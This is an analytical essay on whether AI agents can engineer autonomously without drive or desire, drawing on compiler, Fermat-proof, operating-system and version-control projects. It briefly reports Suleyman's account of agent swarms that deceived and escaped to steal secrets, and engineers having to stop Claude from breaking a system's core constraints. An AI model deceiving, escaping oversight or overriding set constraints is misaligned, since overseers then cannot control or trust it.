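# Can AI engineer on its own, and does it matter that it may lack drive, desire and willpower?

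## The claim that AI cannot engineer because it wants nothing

Engineering is devising a system, component or process that meets a need within constraints such as cost, safety and time. Until recently only people did it, but companies now sell AI agents that do parts of it. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, reading the result of each step before it chooses the next. Agents have produced whole compilers, operating system prototypes and circuit boards with little human help, but a person still tells them what to build. Some engineers and writers see this as a sign that AI wants nothing, and so lacks an engineer's desire to make the thing work.

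### Who makes the claim

Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer who co-founded the computer maker Oxide, claimed that AI cannot engineer because it wants nothing. He made the claim in *Intelligence is not Enough* (Cantrill, 2023), a talk at a developers' conference in October 2023, in response to people who fear that a superintelligent program could wipe out humanity. Most versions of that fear assume that the program could engineer new weapons, so Cantrill asked whether engineering takes intelligence alone.

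Cantrill based his argument on Oxide's experience of building a new server computer. The processor would not come out of reset, and the team spent several weeks running experiments, including wiring up pins that should have made no difference. It eventually found that the voltage regulator set the right voltage but never sent the processor the message confirming it. The processor maker's own test tool did not check for that message. Later, a network card started up only some of the time, until the team discovered that it needed a second reset, a step that had gone unnoticed in older firmware. Cantrill credited the repairs to resilience, teamwork, rigour, optimism and curiosity. He concluded that programs lack "the willpower, the desire, the drive" for this kind of experimentation, so AI can be useful to engineers but cannot engineer autonomously.

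The stories are good evidence about how one human team got through. They are weaker evidence about machines, since Cantrill's slides list no attempt by a program at the same bugs. They also mix two difficulties. One is discouragement, which is a matter of motive. The other is bad information, since the documentation was wrong and the fix was often something that "shouldn't" have worked. The web developer Jim Nielsen, writing approvingly of the talk in *Notes from Bryan Cantrill's "Intelligence is not Enough"*, stresses the bad information. He reports that a superintelligence would never have suggested the fixes because they contradicted everything on record. Whether or not that is true, it is a point about knowledge, and a highly motivated machine would face the same problem.

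A second statement, from 2025, leaves character aside and concentrates on initiative. According to ShiftMag's *What is Agency, Why AI Agents Lack It*, an article in a magazine for software developers, agents begin work only when a user prompts them, cannot discover for themselves what would be valuable, and have no values that would push them to act on their own. Good engineers do all of this, so agents remain tools. Daniel Dines, founder of the automation company UiPath, makes a similar point in Jasiński's 2026 interview *Dines*: AI cannot initiate action, even on the scale of sensing that a customer is unhappy and offering a discount. (Dines sells companies the means to work around AI's limits, which is some reason for caution.)

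The philosopher Barry Smith and his co-author Jobst Landgrebe make a bolder version of the claim. They argue that machines cannot have a will, as University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) reports. Cantrill's later version is milder. In *The peril of laziness lost* (2026) he calls language models an extraordinary tool for software engineering but complains about what they build when nobody restrains them. Human programmers simplify because their time is short. Models, he argues, have no such reason to save effort, so they pile up code and will not simplify it "of their own volition". The missing motive is now the wish to avoid trouble rather than the will to go on, and the claim is closer to "engineers badly if left alone" than to "cannot engineer".

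### How an agent works

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a command itself, so it writes a request for a tool, such as a program that edits files, and other software carries out the request. This software, called the harness, is everything around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and the signal to continue or stop.

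*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a tool request or a message for the user. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool request, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

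Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for building agents on its Claude models, describes a small job. A user asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run, and three tests fail. It requests the contents of the code and test files, edits the code, and has the tests run again. All three pass. The loop ends when the model writes a sentence reporting the fix and requests no further tool. A developer can also cap the number of tool-using rounds or the money spent. A cap of two rounds would have stopped this job before the repair.

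An agent's memory over a long job is also largely external, consisting of text that the harness stores, shortens and resends. Codex sends the entire conversation with every request, and GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same practice for GitHub's Copilot agent. A model's context window is the amount of text, input and output together, that it can handle in one call. When a conversation grows too long for it, Codex replaces the conversation with a condensed version and carries on.

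A turn ends when the model writes a reply with no tool request in it or the harness reaches a limit. Neither event is a sign of fatigue or satisfaction. The next message restarts the work, and its sender doesn't have to be human. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) counts other agents among an agent's possible users.

It also raises the question of what exactly is supposed to lack drive. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness Engineering*, hold that the capacity to do software engineering belongs to a whole system and write it as

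C_system = F(C_model, C_harness, C_environment, T)

where the first three terms on the right stand for what the model can do, what the harness supports and what the surrounding software exposes, and T is the range of tasks. The function F has no worked-out form, so the formula states a position and predicts no numbers. The position has a consequence, though. When a person steps in to point an agent to the right file or to interpret a failed test, Zhong and Zhu count this as a gap in the harness, and they propose measuring the number of such interventions per run. An observer who saw the same intervention might have blamed the model's lack of initiative. Their own trial covers a single controlled task, which is too little to show how often their diagnosis is the right one.

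The last part is the verifier, which determines whether the work is correct. It can be a test suite, as in Anthropic's example, a proof checker or a human reviewer. Verifying and stopping are separate events, since the model could have written the same cheerful sentence without running any tests. For that reason, Zhong and Zhu want harnesses to demand evidence of completion. Some work has no obvious verifier. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a developer who spent weeks following AI into architectural dead ends. The developer said that design lacks the right answer that code has, at least locally, because code compiles and passes its tests.

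### The decisions in a project

A machine may make some of the decisions in an engineering project and not others, so its autonomy can be partial. Under ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs, 2025*, the standard that university engineering courses must meet for ABET accreditation, design includes identifying opportunities, developing requirements, generating several solutions, evaluating them and making trade-offs. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of 355 papers, divides software work into requirements, architecture and design, implementation, testing, and maintenance, and notes that developers can move back and forth between them. Combining these lists, with the decision to stop as a separate item, gives seven decisions. The table applies them to Anthropic's small repair job.

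| Decision | What it settles | Who or what settles it in the repair job |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | What is worth building or fixing | The user |
| Specifying | What would count as success | Whoever wrote the tests |
| Designing | The shape of the solution and its trade-offs | The model, within the existing code |
| Building | How to produce the solution | The model |
| Checking | Whether the result meets the specification | The test suite, which the model chose to run |
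| Deciding it is finished | When to stop, release or hand over | The model ends the turn; the user accepts the result or does not |
| Maintaining | What to change later, as faults and new needs appear | Nobody, until someone sends another prompt |

Under this approach, autonomy is the share of a project's decisions that the system makes without a person, and it must be judged decision by decision. In the repair job, autonomy is high for the decisions in the middle of the table and low for those at both ends.

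Jiyan He and colleagues (2026) tried to rate their own work in this way in *ZGCM-1*, which describes how they used agents heavily to build an open language model for mathematics and search. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task on a scale from level 1, where AI assists with single steps, to level 5. At level 4, AI plans and executes alone within objectives that people define, and at level 5 it also identifies research objectives. The team settled on level 4 for two operational kinds of task, which included experimentation and deployment, level 2 for designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithm, and level 3 for the other seven. Only one of the 99 ratings was a 5. These are opinions about a single project from the people who ran it, but the gap between the operational and design tasks does not depend on small differences in scoring, because no contributor rated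 either design task above level 3.

People can also make their decisions between the phases of a project. *A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education* (2026) describes a method in which an agent works through a whole phase without asking permission for each action, once the phase has begun and the necessary documents exist. Developers keep control by inspecting and changing the specifications, designs and tests that connect one phase to the next.

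Writers use "autonomy" to mean different things. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) reserves the word for the capacity to formulate one's own goals. An agent that builds a compiler alone at someone's request has no autonomy by that definition, but it has a great deal if autonomy is measured by how many decisions the agent makes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses the word for how far designers intend an agent to run without its user, and shows that they can vary this while the model's capability stays the same. An agent that asks for approval at every step may therefore do so because someone built it that way. Cantrill's "cannot engineer autonomously" fits more than one of these meanings, and it is a much stronger claim if it means that AI cannot build things on its own than if it means that AI cannot choose what to build.

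The claim is most interesting for open-ended engineering, which means building something that works when neither the steps nor the full specification is given in advance. Engineering can be difficult without being open-ended. ABET calls a problem complex if, for example, it has no obvious solution or involves many sub-problems, and a task can meet that description even when its specification is complete. When Oxide's processor would not start, nobody knew the steps to fix it, but everybody knew that success meant getting the chip to start. Deciding what sort of computer to build in the first place was fully open-ended.

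### The argument, and two senses of wanting

Set out in steps, the claim runs as follows.

1. Open-ended engineering requires whoever does it to start work, to choose between goals and designs, and to persist through failure.
2. Starting, choosing and persisting require drive, desire and willpower.
3. Current AI systems have no drive, desire or willpower.
4. So current AI systems cannot do open-ended engineering.

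Drive is whatever makes a system begin and resume work without an outside prompt. Desire is a standing preference for some outcome, which gives action its direction. Willpower is keeping to a goal when the system could stop or do something easier. If these words keep the same meaning throughout, the conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 3 claims more than the argument needs, because if all three motives are necessary, the absence of one is enough. A critic who finds willpower in an agent refutes the premise as written, but a defender can reply that the agent still lacks drive.

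The first premise is that whoever does the engineering must also do the starting, choosing and persisting. A project needs someone to start it too, but that can be a customer or a manager, and human engineers regularly take on other people's projects. If the premise did not specify who must do these things, the argument would show only that someone must.

The larger difficulty is that each motive can be understood in a functional sense, by what it makes a system do, or in a felt sense, as something its owner experiences.

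| Motive | Functional sense | Felt sense |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | The system begins and resumes work without an outside prompt | An urge to get going; restlessness when idle |
| Desire | The system steers towards the same outcome across different situations | The outcome appeals; its absence bothers |
| Willpower | The system keeps to its goal when an easier course is open | The effort of resisting temptation |

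Chess programs are the stock example. Stockfish, one of the strongest, defends its king and exploits its opponent's mistakes, so in the functional sense it wants to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, write in their book that whether it really wants to is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay criticising them, argues that the answer affects what one should predict. O'Reilly's *AI's desire* contrasts an AI that wins a game of Go with an AI that wants to play one. Even in the functional sense, which leaves feelings out, wanting to play would require something that winning does not, such as starting a game unasked or choosing Go over another pastime.

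Writers use both senses to support premise 3, often side by side. ShiftMag uses the functional sense when it complains that agents wait for a prompt, as does *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, when it says that they "do not take action unless explicitly invoked." Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, uses both. In Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*, a 2026 opinion article, he writes that agents do not feel, experience or suffer, and in the next sentence that they have no "innate preferences or underlying motivations". He later describes swarms of agents that coordinated, deceived and escaped in order to steal secrets. These statements are consistent only if he is denying that the agents had experiences, or that their goals were their own in origin, and not that they pursued goals at all.

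If premise 2 uses the functional sense and premise 3 the felt one, the conclusion doesn't follow, even though each premise is plausible. Work does need something to set it going, and many people will readily grant that a coding agent feels no urge to begin. But the agent could lack that feeling and still have something that sets it going. The same reasoning would show that a heart-lung machine cannot circulate blood, because circulation requires something that pumps and the machine has no heart muscle. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false because pumping doesn't require heart muscle. Cantrill's 2026 essay comes close to the same step when it moves from the claim that models feel no need to save anyone's time to the claim that they will make systems larger. He may well be right about the code, but finding out requires examining it.

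A defender can repair the argument by keeping to one sense in both premises. If both are functional, they are claims about behaviour, which tests and records of real projects can support or refute. If both are about feeling, premise 3 is easier to accept, but premise 2 needs more defence because it now means that nothing could carry an open-ended project through without experiencing its motives.

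A mixed version of the claim joins the two senses with the premise that nothing can have the function without the feeling. The Hinternet's essay leans toward this version. *Motivation in AI*, a forum post from the time of GPT-4, also finds AI unmotivated but leans the other way. It defines motivation as a push to do things for reasons and points out that the push need not be pleasant, as when someone works under threat. The example suggests that motivation doesn't require enjoyment, though a threatened worker presumably still feels fear. Human examples can't easily show more than this. Oxide's engineers kept working on the processor for weeks and no doubt felt something the whole time, so their success cannot show whether the feeling was necessary or whether persistence was enough.

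## Autonomy: what AI has built and what people supplied

Claims about AI's drive, desire and willpower should be tested against records of real projects if they are claims about behaviour. Several such records appeared in 2026, covering work that ran for days or weeks, including one job that specialists had expected to take years. How much credit the AI deserves depends on who set the goal and wrote the specification, who built the verifier, who divided the work, who stepped in along the way and who judged the result. Headlines tended to give the AI all the credit.

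### A C compiler

A compiler translates code into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents running the model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for C, the main language of the Linux operating system. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, cost just under $20,000, and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three families of processor. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, produces a playable copy of the game Doom, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

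Carlini, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, chose the project. He had already used it to find the limits of earlier Claude models. Of those, only the most recent, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites, and that compiler still could not compile any big real program. For the new attempt he specified an optimising compiler with no outside dependencies that was compatible with GCC (the free compiler normally used to build Linux), could compile the Linux kernel and was designed to support several kinds of processor. He also fixed a few points of internal design, such as having programs pass through an intermediate form in which each variable receives a value only once, which makes code easier to optimise. He left the agents to work out how to build it, without internet access.

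The brief was short but specific. C has a published standard, and the requirement to be compatible with GCC settles most of what the standard leaves open, because the compiler should do whatever GCC does. Generations of programmers had, in effect, already written the specification. The agents had to work out the steps themselves, but they seldom had to decide what the finished compiler should do.

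There was no lead agent, and nobody assigned the individual tasks. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project, and a shared copy sat in Git, the standard software for tracking changes to code. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file into a shared folder, named, for example, "parse_if_statement.txt". If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git accepted only one file, and the other agent had to pick something else. The agent then did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, sent back its own and deleted the file. Its session then ended, and the harness started a new one, with only the code and the progress notes as a record of earlier work. The agents had no other way to communicate. In most cases, Carlini writes, an agent took the "next most obvious" problem.

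He did give some agents special roles. One merged duplicate code, since models often reimplement existing functions. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the code it produced and the documentation. Another criticised the design as a Rust developer would.

Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the feedback the agents received. He thinks the verifier has to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. He looked for good existing test suites, wrote scripts that tried to build well-known open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added an automatic check to block such changes.

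He also had to adapt the tests for AI agents. Thousands of lines of output would have filled an agent's context window, so the tests printed a few lines and put the rest in a file. Claude has no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could detect when something that used to work had broken. The samples differed between agents so that together they still covered everything.

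While hundreds of separate tests were failing, 16 agents could each work on a different one. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile. Then they got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Compiling the kernel is one huge task, so 16 agents were no better than one. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the other agents' fixes.

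To get the agents unstuck, Carlini wrote a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, picked at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could narrow the search by recompiling some of those files with GCC. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files at the same time. A few faults appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further round of systematic elimination.

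This was the most important intervention of the project. The agents were still working, if anything too busily, but they needed a way to divide the problem into pieces. That is ordinary engineering insight, and this time it came from a person. The method also depended on having a finished compiler for the same language to compare against, which someone building the first system of its kind would not have.

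The compiler has several defects, and Carlini lists them plainly:

- An x86 computer starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux needs a small piece of code to get through it. The agents' compiler can produce correct code for this stage, but the result is over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The compiler therefore hands this stage to GCC, which Carlini calls cheating. On ARM and RISC-V processors it needs no such help.
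- The assembler and linker, the programs that turn a compiler's output into something a computer can run, were still buggy. Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration.
- With every optimisation switched on, the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation switched off.
- It fails on some programs, so it cannot simply replace an existing compiler, and an expert Rust programmer would have written it better.

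Carlini tried hard to get several of these fixed and mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. He judged that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. Stronger models have come out since, so the list shows only what agents could do in February.

Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes the supervision as minimal and warns of key caveats. *Truth or Dare*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, points to limits in coordination, validation and completeness, and to the responsibilities developers must take on. "Minimal" is accurate if supervision means approving each step, since Carlini wasn't in the conversation. But he supervised through the tests, which took up most of his working time on the project. He writes that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. Having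 once broken into companies' software for a living, he worries about programmers releasing code that nobody has personally checked.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means spelling out everything that human readers take for granted, so that a computer can check every step. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if each line follows from earlier ones. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a multi-year effort to formalise a proof of the theorem since 2024.

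In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The job has much in common with building a very large program, because it involves a lot of code that all has to fit together. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 theorems in the finished proof, about 533,000 smaller supporting results and 13 million lines of code, 2.5 million of them generated boilerplate. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant for the same work, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation.

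The idea came from Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for formalising mathematics. Several early attempts failed, according to Anthropic's announcement. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page by the Columbia laboratory behind the tool that solved the problem, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. About 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

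The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform designed by Peng's group. It kept a graph in which every statement pointed to the smaller statements it depended on. An agent could split a statement it found too hard, and other agents could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. The platform stored statements and proofs in separate files so that dozens of agents could work without editing the same text. It also described each statement in ordinary language so that agents could find and reuse results. As with Carlini's GCC test, people changed the environment so that many agents could see which parts of the problem were available to work on.

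People did little during the run. The only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem, and Anthropic reports that they wrote no mathematics. They "occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement". Peng would say, for example, that one topic sounded important, or that the agents should finish Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients, soon. According to the log, a human reviewer also remarked on which of Mazur's arguments one part of the proof had followed. An agent reread that part and agreed. The part was already proved, so the remark improved the agent's account of the proof but did not help to find it.

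The agents planned, divided and reviewed the rest. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked whether it was true as written, which caught several false ones early. But reviewers also made mistakes. On the last morning, an agent reported that it had approved a false statement in review because it had argued a case instead of computing it. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample before any other work relied on the statement. The agents' forecasts were also poor, and most were too pessimistic. On the fifth morning, the shared plan listed the rest of Mazur's theorem as one to three weeks of work, and the agents finished it that night. Five days later, a step that one agent had estimated would take "weeks" took just over two hours, partly because an earlier proof contained most of what it needed.

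The agents built on earlier human work. Their proof follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument, written by the mathematicians Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. It uses Mathlib, a library of formal proofs that volunteers have built up over years, and adapts 106 files from two earlier projects, one of them Buzzard's. The agents' notes show them recalling the published literature from memory and sometimes getting it wrong. One agent remembered that a certain count was 1, noticed that this contradicted a formula, and concluded that it must be 2. People had decided in advance what to prove and broadly how, and the agents worked out the millions of lines needed to do it.

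Lean is the strictest verifier in any of these projects, but someone still had to decide what counted as finished. Prove2Me checks each statement separately, assuming that the statements below it hold. When the platform marked the theorem as proved, a person on the team asked whether that was the whole thing. An agent answered that the proof had not yet been checked end to end, and that the team still had to recompile everything from source and confirm that the pieces fitted together without circular reasoning. The recheck succeeded, and two independent checking programs accepted the proof. One of them also confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and said that it assumes only the axioms of mathematics and is robust enough for others to build on. But it is not yet in a form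 that would be accepted into Mathlib, so a correct proof can still fall short of what its likely users want.

In November Anthropic repeated the result without Prove2Me and without a researcher steering the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, Peng and three colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model finished in 28.7 hours. They used about 2 billion output tokens (the units of text a model produces), a third as many as the earlier effort, and their proof was a seventh as long.

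The researchers gave the agents 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also supplied the definitions for these statements, one sentence on the classical route, and 47 lemmas, or auxiliary results, from the August proof. They named one agent as lead and the other 999 as helpers, and told the lead to divide the work. Each agent had its own small virtual machine, because earlier trials on a single shared machine had run out of memory, disk or processor time at about 100 agents. The agents had Git and an empty database for communication, but no internet access, and a program screened every command before it ran.

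The lead agent took over from there. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, describes the run almost hour by hour. In the first ten minutes the lead set up five tables in the database, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It then put 16 or 17 agents on each statement. After 27 minutes the team had proved three. Helpers reported that 47 others were too hard for the time available, so the lead set those aside and moved almost all the agents to the remaining ten, which the team proved in about 70 minutes. The team then returned to the hard ones. By then helpers had begun to create subtasks and claim them without waiting for the lead.

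The last obstacle was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's argument depends. One agent had earlier put the chance of finishing it below 1%. The lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They broke it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and proved it after 28.4 hours. Lean confirmed the whole theorem 18 minutes later.

Between the two runs, agents took over the job of organising themselves. In August they needed a platform that specialists had designed. In November they started with an empty database and built their own system in ten minutes. Carlini's agents got stuck on the kernel in February because they were all working on one indivisible task, whereas the November agents split their hardest task into thousands of parts unaided. The models and problems differed, and a proof is easier to split than a kernel that has to boot, but the agents still did more of the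 dividing themselves.

The change in human input is less straightforward. The November team got no comments on priorities, and automatic messages replaced people's encouragement. The harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each urging it to keep going. But people had prepared more for this run than for the first. The team started with 59 milestones that the August agents had not been given, and choosing the milestones of a long proof is a large part of its design. Agents had done some of this preparation too, by writing the 47 lemmas in August. For these reasons, the drop from 11 days to 28.7 hours and the jump from dozens of agents to 1,000 both overstate the gain from the better model. Martin calls the run a "toy experiment".

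### An operating system prototype

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, with a demonstration that looks more open-ended than a compiler or a proof. An Anthropic engineer asked the model to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* describes them as writing, testing and reviewing code for eight days without a break. If all of them ran throughout, they used about 22 years of machine time.

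The result starts up on a laptop. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable e Mythos 5.2* says it has its own kernel, drivers for disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, a windowing system, a login screen, an installer and some built-in Claude features. It also says the model interprets general instructions, identifies the tasks they imply and assigns them to specialised agents. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says more generally that the model can run ambiguous engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand agents.

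This project is most interesting on the question of autonomy because a request for an operating system leaves so much open. A C compiler has to agree with GCC, and a proof has to satisfy Lean. An operating system needs a kernel, but it doesn't have to include a login screen or an installer, and its windows could behave in many ways. The list of features alone doesn't show whether the engineer asked for these or the agents decided that a proper system ought to have them. If the agents decided, they did some of the specifying that people did in the compiler and Fermat projects. *Claude Fable 5.2 e Mythos 5.2 di Anthropic* (2026), a second article from the Italian site Punto Informatico, says of the whole launch that it is not yet clear how decisive human intervention was.

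There is also no obvious verifier for an operating system. Thousands of pieces must work together for it to start up on a laptop, but a badly flawed system can still pass that test. An operating system also has to keep files intact when the power fails, stop one program from reading another's memory, and run on machines other than its developer's. Each of those properties needs its own tests, and someone has to think of them. The agents tested and reviewed the code themselves, so the quality of the result depends on how well they chose what to test. Carlini's compiler could build Linux and a playable version of Doom, but readers learned how far it was from a usable product from his list of defects. The word "prototype" suggests that Anthropic also distinguishes its system from a usable product.

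The demonstration does show that, from a single request, the model could organise eight days of coordinated work on a system with many different parts. A year earlier, a person would have had to split up the same job.

### Three electronic devices

Hardware makes up a small share of the announcements, but it matters here because Cantrill's argument began with it. Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* says these were a home hub for a voice assistant, a USB speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet, and that the electronics company Diode supported their manufacture.

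Designing such a device means choosing components that work together, connecting them correctly and laying them out on a circuit board. Much of this resembles programming, since an agent can write the design as text or code and run automatic checks for missing connections or parts placed too close together. But a programmer who makes a mistake can try again in seconds, while a mistake on a circuit board means ordering a new board and waiting for it to arrive. The agent also needs someone to make the board, connect the power and touch a probe to a pin, unless a company has automated those steps.

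Diode's role shows that people or another company's equipment took over when physical work was needed. The agents were limited by what they could physically access, as human engineers are, since few of them make their own boards.

The devices count against the broadest reading of the claim that AI cannot engineer, because they are real, working objects that meet a need within constraints. They bear less directly on Cantrill's own examples. Oxide's trouble started only once there was a finished board to test. A speakerphone is also far simpler than a server, and its designer can use parts already proven in thousands of earlier products. To judge whether an agent could have got through Oxide's weeks of debugging, it would help most to know what happened between the first board and the working one for each of the three devices, including how many revisions it needed and who found the faults.

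### Scion, a system in daily use

The compiler, the proofs, the operating system and the devices were all demonstrations that no business depended on, but Anthropic needed its own version-control system to work. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」*, a Japanese article from the autumn of 2026, describes how the company replaced Git for its main code repository with a system called Scion. Agents were writing so much code that the number of changes merged each day had risen from about 2,500 in May to over 30,000 in September. Each compressed working copy of the repository took up more than 25 gigabytes, and automated tests alone fetched about 25 million copies a day. Git gives every user a complete copy of a project so that they can work offline, but almost all users were now agents and automated jobs that were always connected.

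Seven people built Scion and about half a dozen related systems, and moved the company to Scion in five months. Claude did much of the programming. For instance, it rewrote the software that imports data from Git, which had been mostly written by hand. The new version used a twentieth of the memory and ran four times as fast. Claude also produced simulations and stress tests so thorough that Scion became one of the best-tested programs the team had worked on. Every engineer on the project rated Claude better than themselves at writing code.

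Engineers kept the decisions about the system as a whole and its trade-offs, and they often had to stop Claude when it broke one of the system's core constraints or made something more elaborate than necessary. This independently supports Cantrill's later complaint that models left to themselves build too much. The engineers use the models all day and work for the company that sells them, so they had little reason to exaggerate the fault. The work began with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, so Scion cannot show whether Fable 5.2, which Anthropic advertises as having "strong architectural judgment", would need as much restraint.

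The engineers have also changed how they check code. They review what each change is meant to achieve instead of reading the code line by line, and leave the details to automatic tests that run after the change goes in and before the system goes live. If changes conflict, Claude repairs them.

Scion also offers an example of maintenance, which rarely comes up in a demonstration that ends when the result works. The team has set Claude to watch the health of individual components from the company's chat channels, where it picks up subtle problems that people used to miss. Claude decides whether something needs attention, a decision no one was responsible for in a one-off repair job, though people chose which components it should watch.

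### The decisions people kept

People chose the compiler, the theorem, the operating system and Scion as projects, so these projects cannot show whether agents would have chosen well. They are better evidence about the decisions that came after. Between February and November, agents took over almost all decisions about how to divide the work, at least in the demonstrations. People still mostly decided what counted as success, either by building the verifier, as Carlini did, or by picking a task that already had a good one.

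That second option could apply to any list of AI's achievements, because a company picks its own demonstrations and has every reason to prefer projects with a clear sign of success, such as Linux booting or Lean accepting a proof. People kept far more of the design work for themselves in the one project here that they needed for their daily work. This may be partly because the stakes were higher and partly because no test can settle which trade-off a company should want.

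| Project | Goal and specification | Verifier | Dividing the work | Stepping in | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, February | Carlini, in a short brief that relied on GCC as the model | Carlini, using existing test suites and his own tests | Agents claimed tasks; Carlini assigned special roles | Carlini added tests and the comparison with GCC | Carlini, who listed the defects |
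| Fermat, August | People wrote the one-line theorem; its proof was already in print | Lean | Agents, on a platform that people had designed | People changed platform after failed attempts, then commented on priorities | Two checking programs and Buzzard |
| Fermat, November | People supplied 60 statements, definitions and a one-sentence route | Lean and an automatic grader | The lead agent, and later the helpers too | No researcher; 19 automatic reminders | Lean |
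| Operating system, November | An Anthropic engineer set the task; the origin of the detailed features is unclear | Agents tested and reviewed the code | Fable 5.2 | Limited, by IlSoftware.it's account | Anthropic showed it running on a laptop |
| Three devices, November | Unclear | Whether the finished devices worked | Unclear | Diode supported manufacture | Anthropic reported that they worked |
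| Scion, in daily use | Engineers, who also kept the overall design | Automatic tests, many of them by Claude | Engineers decided the structure; Claude wrote much of the code | Engineers often stopped Claude from breaking constraints or over-designing | Engineers, who review the purpose of each change |

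## Task length: what tests of long engineering work show

Demonstrations such as the compiler and the Fermat proofs show what agents can do at their best, but reveal little about how often they fail. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method, are better for that because researchers count the failures too. Several groups have built benchmarks from engineering work that would take a person days or weeks.

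### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR publishes the results and explains where they come from on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

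METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person distorts less than an ordinary average. For tasks without a reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.

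Next, an agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. This gives a success rate for each task, which generally falls as tasks get longer.

Finally, METR fits a curve to those rates. The curve is logistic, which means that it has an S shape and stays between 0 and 1. It uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling assumptions, and it simplifies to

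p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^β has to equal one quarter, which puts the 80% horizon at h × (1/4)^(1/β).

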